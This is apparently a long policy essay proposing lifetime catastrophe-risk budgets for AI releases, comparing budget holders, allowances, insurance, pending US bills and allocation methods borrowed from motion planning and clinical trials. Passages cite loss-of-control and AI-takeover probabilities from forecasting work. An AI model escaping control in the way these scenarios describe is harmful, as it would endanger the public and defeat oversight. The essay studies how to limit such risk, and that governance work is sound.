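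Finally, Behrens and Özcan found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, while companies must show that they meet the standard and accept inspections. When they wrote, AI safety depended mainly on companies regulating themselves. California and the EU have since imposed legal duties on developers, but neither has set a maximum probability of catastrophe. NASA and the military ranges are partial exceptions to outside regulation, because they set limits for their own missions and can decide when to waive them. An AI company with its own risk budget would be in much the same position, but most of the people it put at risk would be outside the company.

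## Who would hold the budget

To run a lifetime risk budget, someone has to choose the total, record how much of it each release uses, and stop any release that would exceed what is left. A company could do this for its own models, a group of developers for its members, a national regulator for one country, or an international body for many countries. Who holds the budget matters because the risks allowed under separate budgets add up, just as the risks from separate releases do.

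### Five budgets of 5%

If five developers each have a 5% budget and use all of it, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.95^5, or 22.6%, even though each has stayed within its limit. This assumes the five risks are independent. If all the developers' models shared a flaw, the total could be as low as 5%.

If the risks are independent, each of the five companies could use only about 1.02% to keep the total at 5%. A sixth company with the same allowance would raise the total to 6.0%. The right limit for each company depends on how many others there are, so no company can work it out from its own models alone. National budgets combine in the same way, so three countries that each held their developers to a total of 5% would together allow 14.3%.

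### What each holder could control

No one has set up any of these arrangements for AI, so the table describes how they would probably work.

| | Each developer | National regulator | Group of developers | International body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the total? | The company's board | Lawmakers or the regulator | The members, by negotiation | Governments, by treaty |
| Who keeps the account? | Company staff | The regulator | An auditor chosen by the members | International inspectors |
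| Who can stop a release? | The company's leaders | The regulator, by law | The members, through penalties in their contract | Governments that have signed the treaty |
| Merger | The new company may claim both budgets | The regulator combines the two records | The members' shares combine | Countries may dispute whose share the new company uses |
| New entrant | Brings a new budget, or none | Needs a share of the national total | Can refuse to join | Needs a share from its government, which may not have signed |
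| Stolen weights | The developer can't stop the thief | The law may not reach a thief abroad | The contract doesn't bind the thief | Governments can act only in countries that have signed |
| Openly released model | The developer can't recall it | The regulator can forbid it at home but not abroad | Members can't stop outsiders from publishing one | Governments can forbid it in countries that have signed |

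A risk budget that a company sets for itself is the easiest kind to start, but also the easiest to abandon. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the safety policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of the changes were only clarifications, and revising a policy as evidence comes in is sensible. But if the policy capped total risk, Anthropic could raise the cap through the same approval process. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether the resulting risk was acceptable.

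A single national budget would handle mergers better than separate company budgets. Suppose two companies have 5% budgets and each has used 3%. Together they have used 5.9%, so a merged company with one 5% budget couldn't release anything more. If merged companies keep both budgets, a developer that has used up its own could buy a small company to get more. Under a national budget, a merger wouldn't change the total used.

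Theft is harder to deal with because a thief won't follow any budget. The budget holder could count the risk of theft against the developer's budget in advance. If there is a 10% chance that someone will steal a model, and a stolen copy without safeguards would have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, theft alone uses 0.2 percentage points of the budget. Better security would then save part of the budget. A wide agreement could also reduce the number of potential thieves. Anthropic recommends securing the most capable models against the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime, but developers inside the regime would not have to treat one another as threats.

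Anyone who publishes a model's weights gives up the power to retire it or to stop others from removing its safeguards, so all the model's future risk has to be counted against the budget on the day of release. If the publisher is abroad, a regulator that counts the model reduces the allowance of domestic developers who had no part in releasing it, but a regulator that leaves it out understates the risk its citizens face.

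Any outside holder would also need a definition of a release that companies couldn't evade by calling a new model an update or a private test. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) address a similar problem in limiting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities, and they would rather it cover too much than too little.

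An international body could cover the most risk, but it would depend on governments to enforce its decisions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. Amodei wants the United States to work with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. He opposes a complete halt, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. A government that agreed might also refuse to stop AI development when an international budget ran out.

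### The rush to use a shared allowance

A shared cap gives each developer a reason to hurry. Suppose two developers have 1 percentage point of risk left between them, and each has a model with a 1% hazard that another year of safety work would reduce to 0.5%. If both wait, both can release their models within the limit. But if only one waits, the other can use the whole point by releasing now. Each is therefore tempted to release immediately, and society may get one riskier model instead of two safer ones for the same total risk.

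Fixed shares would remove this temptation. With half a point each, neither developer could release its model until it had done the extra work. But someone would have to divide the total. Equal shares would reward a company for splitting itself in two, while shares based on past sales would favour established companies. The holder could keep a reserve for new entrants, but that would leave less for everyone else.

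### Tradable allowances

Another solution is to let developers buy and sell their shares. Tradable "risk contracts" for existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, were proposed at least as early as 2016. They work like carbon dioxide emission permits. Anyone who wants to run an experiment that might destroy the world must hold enough allowances to cover the risk. Trading only transfers allowances, so the total stays fixed as long as everyone follows the rules. When a seller can't be sure that a buyer will follow them, the sale cancels part of the allowance to cover that uncertainty. An AI system that builds other AI systems must give them part of its own allowance rather than create a new one.

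In one version, each person alive in 2016 would receive a risk allowance of 10⁻¹⁵. The allowances of about 7.5 billion people would total roughly 1 in 133,000. A release with a 0.5% risk would need almost 670 times that total, so nobody could buy enough allowances to permit it.

The case for a fixed total is that people acting separately can create a combined risk that none of them would choose for the world. Someone might accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the world for an enormous private gain. If a thousand people each took that risk independently, the chance of destruction would be 63%.

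The most serious objection is that risk is much harder to measure than carbon dioxide. A tonne of emissions from one factory does about as much harm as a tonne from another. Nobody can measure a tiny probability of extinction, especially when it depends on conflict. For instance, a threat against an enemy might make war more or less likely.

An upper limit calculated by engineers covers only the dangers in their model. This weakens the reply, open to supporters, that upper limits are enough because engineers can calculate how many backup components a system needs if they know how much each one reduces the chance of failure. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that used the methods of Nobel-winning economists, collapsed even though its risks were low according to its models. A calculated limit can even do harm if people respond by taking more of the risks that the model leaves out.

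Trading also doesn't settle how many allowances there should be or answer the complaint that risks people have already survived should no longer count. The blog post *Secondary Risk Markets* points out that if a regulator auctioned three permits a year to train AI systems, the winners would be the companies that expected the most profit, not those that others considered safest. Allowances measured in risk would partly correct this, because a safer model would need fewer of them. However, a very profitable developer could still outbid a safer one, and a developer that underestimated its risk would buy too few allowances.

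### Insurance as a price on risk

Governments could instead require developers to buy insurance, as many do for drivers. If the premium depends on risk, a company can tell whether a safety measure is worth its cost. In an example from *Secondary Risk Markets*, an insurer charges $1,000 for each small failure that might lead to a disaster. A safety measure costing $5,000 is then worth buying if it prevents six failures but not if it prevents four.

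Insurance doesn't cap the total risk. If the premium for a release with a 0.5% hazard were $1 billion, a developer that expected to earn more than the premium from each release could pay it for forty releases, with a cumulative risk of 18.2%. Higher premiums would discourage some releases, but the total risk would depend on how profitable the models were.

The premiums may also be too low. An insurer could underprice a rare catastrophe for decades without finding out, whereas car insurers that misjudge accidents soon lose money and correct their prices. A developer could choose the insurer with the lowest risk estimate. The post suggests making insurers bet against one another, so that the price moves towards a shared estimate. For example, if one insurer puts a risk at 5% and another at 9%, their bets might lead to a price based on 7%.

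Bets cannot solve the problem for extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings. An insurer also has little reason to charge for losses far beyond its own wealth, since smaller losses would already bankrupt it. The post therefore relies instead on ordinary liability insurance and bets on events observable within a few years, such as lawsuit outcomes.

Neither insurance nor the sale of allowances could compensate anyone after extinction. One alternative is to pay people before the release. If everyone wanted $1,000 to accept a 0.1% chance of death, a developer would owe about $8 trillion to the world's eight billion people. That price would stop almost any release, but a developer that could afford it would still be free to go ahead.

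### What the developers propose

Anthropic's promises to delay its most capable models apply only if it is clearly ahead or if all its close rivals can make strong safety arguments. If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay a model. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell which promise applies. These promises set the standard for a model's safeguards but no maximum for the total risk.

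Anthropic thinks the best way to apply its recommendations across the industry is probably to have outside bodies judge developers' safety arguments. Governments could require these reviews, and until then auditors could carry them out under voluntary agreements. A body with the power to judge these arguments could also keep a shared risk budget, although Anthropic does not propose one.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman said in an accompanying statement, quoted in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and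 human abilities grew. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, and better predictions lower it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that each developer stop at shared limits until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached a set milestone.

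Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to work on shared measures. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) argues that the measure alone is a poor basis for a limit. It describes a model before reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes the finished model capable. Companies could also manipulate it easily, and a limit based on it would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning.

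OpenAI's proposal would not be a risk budget even with a perfect measure of capability, because its limit does not depend on how many models a developer releases. A developer could release forty models just below the limit. The limit can also rise after safety research succeeds, whereas a lifetime budget lets developers release more models only if each carries less risk.

Anthropic has adopted some voluntary limits on its speed. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and the wait may grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Such delays can reduce a model's hazard if the company uses the time well, but they don't limit the number of models or their combined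 risk.

### The antitrust suit

If developers divided a risk budget among themselves, they would be agreeing on how much each could release. Agreements between rivals to limit output are suspect under competition law because they may leave customers with higher prices and fewer products.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

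OpenAI representatives told reporters that they had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). The lawsuit gives companies a reason to be cautious about negotiating a shared risk budget, though it doesn't show that one would be illegal. A cap set by law would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making an agreement with one another.

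### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals, none of which was law in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the models | What it would limit |
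|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Dangerous models, which the government could block, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Release of any advanced model without prior approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Models that fail government safety standards, and the growth of capabilities or of the resources used to develop them |

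Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the original version of the FRONTIER Act in July. That version would have based developers' duties, including independent audits and assessments of catastrophic risk, on their size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, who cosponsored that version, leads the revised bill.

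The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to limiting a whole course of development. The regulator could set a maximum rate of growth in capabilities and require meaningful human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that affect third parties. Liability would encourage developers to prevent disasters, and it could compensate victims if society survived. But most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months, and Anthropic alone would launch about 22 models in that time at its 2026 pace.

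None of the three bills sets a cumulative risk budget. A licensing office under the MONITOR Act could approve a hundred models, each with an independent hazard of 0.13%, and permit a total risk of about 12%. A growth limit under the SAFE AI Act might spread the risk over more years without reducing the eventual total. A regulator under any of the bills would see many of the assessments it needed to track cumulative risk, but Congress would have to set a maximum and require the regulator to refuse releases that would push the total above it.

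### Who should choose the level of risk

The people exposed to a risk have a strong claim to set its level. Developers earn money from a release, while most of the danger falls on people outside the company, so a developer has reason to choose a higher cap than the public would. Adam Schiff, the senator behind the MONITOR Act, argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that self-regulation by technology companies has already failed with social media. He wants independent monitors inside AI companies.

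By the same argument, a national regulator is not representative enough to set a cap on the risk of human extinction. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so a US regulator would also be deciding how much risk the other 96% bear. An international body would represent more of them, though only through their governments, some of which they did not elect.

A common reply is that regulators know too little to decide. Schiff admits to being "far from an expert". Even experts with good access may be unable to share what they learn. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable,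 but the redactions mean that rivals sharing a budget with Anthropic would have to trust an account they couldn't check.

Outside evaluators' access is improving. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They will monitor figures such as how much AI research AI itself performs and how well staff oversee AI agents. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has also set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. None of this yet produces a probability of catastrophe for each release.

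A regulator that depends on companies for information may also let them influence the rules. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticises a leaked draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers, calling it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. If the same companies supplied all the risk estimates, they could make a strict cap ineffective without changing the number in the law.

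Lawmakers' lack of technical knowledge is a better reason to leave the estimates to experts than to let companies choose the cap. Lawmakers could set the cap, and independent assessors with full access could estimate how much of it each release would use. Lawmakers would still need advice about the benefits, which affect how much risk is worth accepting. But weighing benefits against danger is a political decision, and a company's technical knowledge does not entitle it to make that decision for everyone else.

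## How a budget could be spent across releases

Once a lifetime budget is set, its holder still has to decide how much of it each release may use. Several papers on AI describe risk budgets, but these are divided among the parts of a system or the dangers of a single year, not among successive releases.

### What AI papers call a risk budget

Campos and colleagues describe a developer's risk tolerance as a budget that it can "spend" on different capabilities. A company that wanted better coding models could allocate much of its budget to the risk of cyberattacks those models might enable, leaving less for other risks. Experts would advise on the split, considering the benefits of each capability. If the safeguards fell short of the required level, the company would stop development until they reached it. They prefer to set the tolerance as a yearly rate, so the company would get a new budget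 every year, however many models it had released.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, divide the allowable risk of one AI system among its datasets, its hardware and its models. Their software monitors the system's inputs and outputs, continually updates its estimate of the risk from each part, and restricts any part that exceeds its share. If the shares were 2, 3 and 5 units of expected harm, a system with 2.5 units of dataset risk would need correcting even if its total risk were far below 10. This budget limits the current level of risk and is not used up over time, so a system could stay just within it for decades.

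*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, comes closest to proposing a total risk budget divided into smaller limits. In its example, racing to AI that outperforms top human experts carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which regulation might reduce to about 40%. Dividing the 40% among three companies and across months gives each company a limit of roughly 1% per month, which outside assessors would enforce.

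The monthly figure keeps the total near 40% only if development takes about as long as expected. Three companies at 1% a month each would reach a combined risk of 42% after 18 months and 60% after 30. The group would base the monthly figure on a total but enforce only the monthly figure, so a slower programme could exceed the planned total.

### Rules for dividing 5%

The simplest way to spend a lifetime budget is to divide it equally among the planned releases. With a 5% cap and forty planned releases, each may have a hazard of up to 0.125%. If the developer then made sixty releases at that level, the hazards would add up to 7.5%. If it stopped after twenty, at least half the budget would be unused, and the developer might have withheld useful models that the budget could have covered.

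Equal shares have a mathematical advantage, though it is tiny when the hazards are small. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) divides a risk budget among the steps of one AI agent's task. For a fixed sum of risk limits, an equal split gives the highest guaranteed chance that no step goes wrong. Forty equal shares of a 5% budget give a cumulative risk of 4.88%, compared with 5% if one release used the whole budget. The paper also notes that uneven shares may work better in practice when some steps are much harder than others.

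A developer that doesn't know how many models it will release can spend a fixed fraction of the remaining budget on each one. If the budget is 5% and the fraction is one half, the first release may use 2.5%, the second 1.25% and the third 0.625%. The total never exceeds 5%, however many models the developer releases, but the tenth release gets less than 0.005%. At Anthropic's 2026 pace, the developer would reach its tenth release in under eight months. A smaller fraction makes the budget last longer but lowers the limit for the first release.

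| Rule | First release | Tenth release | Fortieth release | Left after forty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for forty releases | 0.125% | 0.125% | 0.125% | Nothing |
| Half of the remainder | 2.5% | 0.005% | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| A tenth of the remainder | 0.5% | 0.19% | 0.008% | 0.07 points |
| A fiftieth of the remainder | 0.1% | 0.083% | 0.045% | 2.2 points |

These rules don't depend on what each model can do. A holder could instead reserve 3 points for five releases with large jumps in ability, at 0.6 points each, and divide the other 2 points among 35 smaller releases, at about 0.057 points each.

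The case for a reserve depends on when the danger comes. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. In the main scenario, three quarters of the danger from developing at full speed comes in the second half of that gain in ability. A 5% risk budget that followed the same pattern would keep 3.75 percentage points for the second half. Gan assumes the three-quarters share, which nobody has measured.

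Reserves also need a definition of a large jump. Otherwise a developer could call a minor upgrade a jump to get the bigger share, or split a real jump into pieces and draw on both parts of the budget. The holder could use effective compute to distinguish large jumps from minor upgrades. Anthropic once used this measure to decide which models needed a full assessment.

### Dividing by benefit

A developer can often reduce the hazard of a release by blocking more topics or admitting fewer customers, but this also reduces the benefit. The best way to divide a risk budget across releases therefore depends on how much more benefit each release would bring if it were allowed slightly more risk.

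At the best division, the last unit of risk buys the same benefit at every release. If it bought more at one release than at another, moving a little risk to the first would increase the total benefit without changing the total risk. With *r* for the risk that a release uses and *B* for its benefit, the condition is

$$\frac{dB_1}{dr_1} = \frac{dB_2}{dr_2} = \cdots = \frac{dB_n}{dr_n}$$

For example, three releases might share a risk budget of 1.4 percentage points, with benefits equal to 1, 2 and 3 times the square root of the risk each uses, in percentage points. The extra benefit per unit of risk is 1, 2 or 3 divided by twice the square root of the risk. Total benefit is highest when this is equal across releases, so the square roots must be in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3 and the risks in the ratio 1 to 4 to 9. The releases therefore get 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 points. Their total benefit is 4.43 units,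 about 8% more than the 4.10 units from equal shares.

Spreading the budget across releases works because each release has diminishing returns, so the first bit of risk adds the most benefit. With increasing returns, it would be better to concentrate the risk in one release. Spreading also requires the benefits of different releases to be independent of one another, but the benefits of AI models are often not independent.

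The rule also fails when a developer can't adjust the hazards. For example, a developer might have 1 percentage point left in its risk budget and three possible releases. One has a hazard of 0.6% and a benefit of 7 units, and the other two each have a hazard of 0.5% and a benefit of 5 units. The first offers the most benefit per unit of risk, but choosing it leaves too little of the budget for either of the others. Choosing the other two instead gives 10 units of benefit rather than 7.

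### A racing driver's safety margin

Engineers who plan robots' movements face a similar problem. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, imagine a racing driver who wants to finish as fast as possible with at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall during the whole race. It is better to vary the distance from the wall, driving close to it at the corner, where this shortens the route, and staying well away on the straight, where going closer would save no time.

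A limit on the chance of a crash at each moment corresponds to a per-release threshold, and a limit for the whole race corresponds to a lifetime budget. Ono and Williams's *Iterative Risk Allocation*, from later the same year, calls the whole-race limit a joint chance constraint. The planner gives each moment its own limit and keeps the sum of these limits within the total. By Boole's inequality, the chance of at least one crash is never more than the sum of the chances at each moment, so the whole-race limit holds even if the risks are not independent.

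The planner starts with the same risk limit for every moment and finds the best route within those limits. At some moments the route stays further from the wall than the limit requires, so part of the allotted risk goes unused. The planner moves some of this unused risk to the moments where the limit constrains the route, then plans again. Each round produces a route at least as good as the last.

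For AI, a plan might give each of three releases 0.5 points. If the first would need only 0.2 even at its most useful, the planner could take back half of the unused 0.3 points and split it equally between the other two. The limits would then be 0.35, 0.575 and 0.575. Repeating this would bring them close to 0.2, 0.65 and 0.65, and the total would stay at 1.5 points.

Ono and Williams tested the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to stay close to the floor of Monterey Bay for 100 seconds, with at most a 5% chance of hitting it. They knew how the vehicle moved, how strongly currents disturbed it and how many steps the plan contained. An AI developer has no comparable knowledge of its future models, so it cannot calculate risk precisely, but it can still use Boole's inequality and move unused risk to where it is most useful.

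*Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tatonnement* uses a market to extend the approach to several vehicles that share one risk limit. Tâtonnement is economists' term for finding a price by trial and error. In the example with three releases, total demand would be 3.5 points at a price of 1 unit of benefit per point of risk, but only 1.4 points are available. Demand would fall to 0.875 points at a price of 2, and would match the available 1.4 at a price of about 1.58, with the points divided among the releases as before. A holder could use such a price without planning every release itself, but it would need honest figures for the benefits.

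### Spending error in a clinical trial

Doctors who run a clinical trial often check the results before the end, in case a drug is clearly working. Each check adds another chance that a useless drug will look effective by luck. Statisticians therefore limit the chance of a false positive over the whole trial, often to 5%, and divide that allowance among the checks.

Earlier methods required statisticians to fix the number of checks in advance. This caused problems when a committee decided to check more often, or when slow recruitment prolonged the trial. *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials* (Lan and DeMets, 1983) removed the requirement. Before the first check, statisticians choose a schedule for how much of the permitted error the trial may have spent by each point in time. Each check can then use whatever has become available since the last one, however many checks the trial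 has.

Lan and DeMets discuss three schedules. Applied to a 5% total, they release the following amounts.

| Schedule | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow start | 0.01% | 0.56% | 2.4% | 5% |
| Even | 1.25% | 2.5% | 3.75% | 5% |
| Fast start | 1.8% | 3.1% | 4.1% | 5% |

An even schedule for a ten-year AI programme would allow half a percentage point of risk a year. A developer that released twelve equally risky models in a year could allow each 0.042 points, and one that released thirty could allow each 0.017. Releasing more models a year would automatically lower the limit for each one, and nobody would have to predict the number of releases.

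Choosing the schedule in advance also suits AI, because a developer that could speed it up after building an attractive model would have little protection against its own enthusiasm.

Two other assumptions from trials fit AI development less well. Statisticians can calculate the chance of a false positive from the mathematics of random variation and control it by deciding how strong the evidence must be at each check, whereas a developer has only an uncertain estimate of a model's hazard. AI development also has no planned end, unlike a trial. The holder could choose an arbitrary end date, or make a fifth of the remaining budget available each year, which would give 1 point in the first year, 0.8 in the second and less each year after that.

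### Keeping the account

A release can keep using up the budget long after its launch. Gan separates step hazard, the danger of moving to a more capable model, from state hazard, the danger of operating a model of a given capability. Step hazard depends on how far the developer advances, while state hazard grows the longer the model is in use.

A developer could count both hazards by deducting their total from the budget at launch. For a model with a step hazard of 0.05 points and a state hazard of 0.005 points a month, a planned service life of 14 months would use 0.12 points. If the developer kept the model in service for longer, it would have to deduct another 0.005 points for each extra month.

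The developer should get credit for withdrawing a model early, but only for the risk this avoids. If it withdrew this model after eight months, it would recover six months' worth, or 0.03 points. If it instead kept the model but added safeguards that halved the remaining risk, it would recover 0.015 points. It should recover less if users moved to another model that was equally open to misuse. Withdrawing a model whose weights are already public should earn no credit.

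Past entries may need correcting. Twenty releases at 0.1 points each would have used 2 points. If an investigation then found that a faulty filter had left eight of them with hazards of 0.3% each, the total would rise to 3.6 points. Evidence that the models had been less dangerous than assessors thought could lower the total, but the fact that no catastrophe had occurred should not be enough to lower it.

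A developer has an incentive to seek reductions in its budget entries but not increases, so outside assessors should review all the entries on fixed dates, not just the ones the developer wants to reopen. The AI Futures Project would average several assessors' estimates, using the same weights for every company, but expects companies to press the assessors for low figures.

Automated forecasts could make frequent reviews practical. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes AI evaluators with read-only access to each company's code, training runs and research notes. They would forecast the probability of dangerous events, such as a biological disaster, within one, three, six and twelve months. A running account of risk could add the three-month forecast each quarter. Adding the twelve-month forecast each quarter would count most of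 the risk four times, because the forecast periods overlap.

A change in how people use a model also calls for a new entry. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) scores a model by multiplying its effective compute by its autonomy and its reach, meaning the share of users and systems it could affect. A regulator would recalculate the score whenever the reach changed. Highly capable models get a minimum value for reach, because a completely isolated model would otherwise score zero. This minimum would suit a budget, since a developer can quickly connect an isolated model to the outside world. The score itself would be unsuitable because it compares each model with the current frontier, so an old model would seem to become safer whenever a better one came out.

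### When the budget runs out

The total would keep rising even if the developer stopped releasing new models, because those already in service would continue to add risk. Six models with a state hazard of 0.005 points a month each would together add 0.36 points a year. If the developer had not reserved part of the budget for this, it would have to withdraw models or exceed the cap. A developer that managed its budget well would therefore stop new releases while it still had enough left to cover the models in service.

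A developer that had used up its budget would have to stop all releases, including internal ones, and also training and testing if the budget counts their risks. It could continue safety research that carried no risk of its own, and could sell access to models whose risk it had already counted against the budget. It could also retire an old model early to make room for a new one, but the new model's risk could not exceed the credit for that retirement.

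Governments have shown they can hold models back for a short time. In June 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Exhausting a risk budget would require an indefinite delay, which would cost the company far more and put more pressure on whoever enforced it.

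A company that has promised to stop may break its promise under that pressure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticises Anthropic for weakening its earlier commitments to pause. It urges the company to restore them and to replace verbal thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk. A budget would supply the number, but the company could still change its mind once the number became inconvenient.

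### Unused risk and bolder releases

Managers with 2 points left may come to feel entitled to use them. A per-release threshold creates the same temptation at every launch, but a budget can make it worse if unused risk expires. A developer that would lose its remaining allowance on 31 December has a reason to launch something before then. Letting it carry the allowance forward removes that reason, but if it used none of its allowance for three years on the even schedule, it would then have 1.5 points available for a single dangerous model.

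A budget also lets developers who improve their safeguards use the reduction in risk to make riskier releases. Economists call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Some later studies found little or no effect, so its size has to be established case by case.

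With AI, risk compensation could cancel a safeguard's entire benefit. If a developer always uses its full share of 0.5 percentage points, a new safeguard thought to halve every hazard lets it release a model that would have carried a 1% hazard without the safeguard. People get a more useful model, but the hazard stays at 0.5%. If the safeguard actually removes only a quarter of the hazard, the model carries a 0.75% hazard, and people are less safe than they were before the safeguard existed.

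Safeguards can increase total risk by making a release possible. A model with a 2% hazard fails a 0.5% threshold, so it isn't released and adds no risk. Safeguards that remove 80% of the hazard bring it down to 0.4%, so the model passes and adds 0.4 percentage points to the total. The benefits of the release may well justify the added risk, and a budget at least limits how often this can happen.

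When a safeguard lowers the risk of a planned release, the holder could cancel part of the budget this frees, so that the public also benefits. If the risk fell from 0.5 points to 0.25, for example, the holder might cancel half of the difference and leave the rest to the developer. The cap would then tighten as safety improved. But if the holder cancelled too much, developers would gain little from inventing safeguards.

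### Early releases and later ones

A developer might spend 4.7 percentage points of a 5-point risk budget on 47 releases that mostly made chatbots more pleasant, and then build a model that could greatly speed up medical research. If the new model's hazard were 0.45%, the remaining 0.3 points would not cover it. This is a serious objection to any rule that allocates the budget to releases in the order they arrive.

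The slow-start schedule would prevent it by allowing only 0.56 points in the first half of the programme. But it would also hold back early models that were useful or that taught developers how to make later ones safe. The great medical model might also never arrive. Nobody can weigh these possibilities accurately years ahead, so a moderate reserve is easier to defend than an extreme one.

Requiring a minimum benefit per point of risk would help here too. If the budget holder expected the best later releases to yield 1.58 units of benefit per point, it could refuse an early release that yielded only 1, even with most of the budget left.

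Safety research can make the remaining budget go further. If it cut the medical model's hazard by a third, the last 0.3 points would be just enough. In Gan's main scenario, a company that pauses for a year at the start to move its capability research to safety reduces the chance of losing control of AI from 75% to 15%. Early safety work is more valuable the longer its lessons last. If half of the early knowledge goes out of date and research becomes three times as productive as models improve, the best time to pause is after about nine months, and the remaining risk is 27%.

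### A ceiling and a running total

Adding a ceiling for each release to a budget reduces many of these problems. Nuclear regulators check both the risk that a change adds and the plant's total risk. For AI, a budget holder could allow a release only if its hazard is at most 0.5%, the running total stays within what the schedule allows so far, and the benefits justify the risk.

The table applies the first two conditions at the end of the fourth year of a schedule that spreads the 5 points evenly over ten years. By then, 2 points have become available and the developer has used 1.7, including the future risk of models in service.

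| Proposed release | Hazard | Total afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small update | 0.1% | 1.8 points | Allow, if the benefits justify it |
| Larger model | 0.4% | 2.1 points | Wait, or reduce the hazard |
| The same larger model, with an old one retired early for a credit of 0.15 points | 0.4% | 1.95 points | Allow, if the benefits justify it |
| Much more capable model | 0.7% | 2.4 points | Refuse until the hazard is at most 0.5% and the total fits |

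The per-release ceiling stops a developer from using its whole 5% budget on one reckless release. The developer needs at least ten releases to use it all, which gives assessors several chances to discover that their estimates are wrong. The running total stops the developer from making a hundred releases that each stay within the ceiling but together exceed the budget.

Gan's results show why even a monthly ceiling is not enough by itself. Two plans both keep the monthly hazard below about 4.9% and delay development by no more than a year. In one, the company spends a year on safety research alone and then keeps putting all its spare computing power into it. This leaves a 2% chance of losing control of AI, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services. In the other, the company spends seven and a half months on safety research and then divides its computing power more evenly.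 Customers lose only 4.1%, but the risk is 8%. Only the first plan fits within a 5% limit on total risk.

The AI Futures Project recommends that companies and the government try out its proposals before they need them. They could try out a combined rule this way by enforcing the per-release ceiling from the start but only recording the cumulative total for the first year or two. They would learn how often assessors had to correct old entries, and by how much, before a wrong total could block a useful model or let a dangerous one through.
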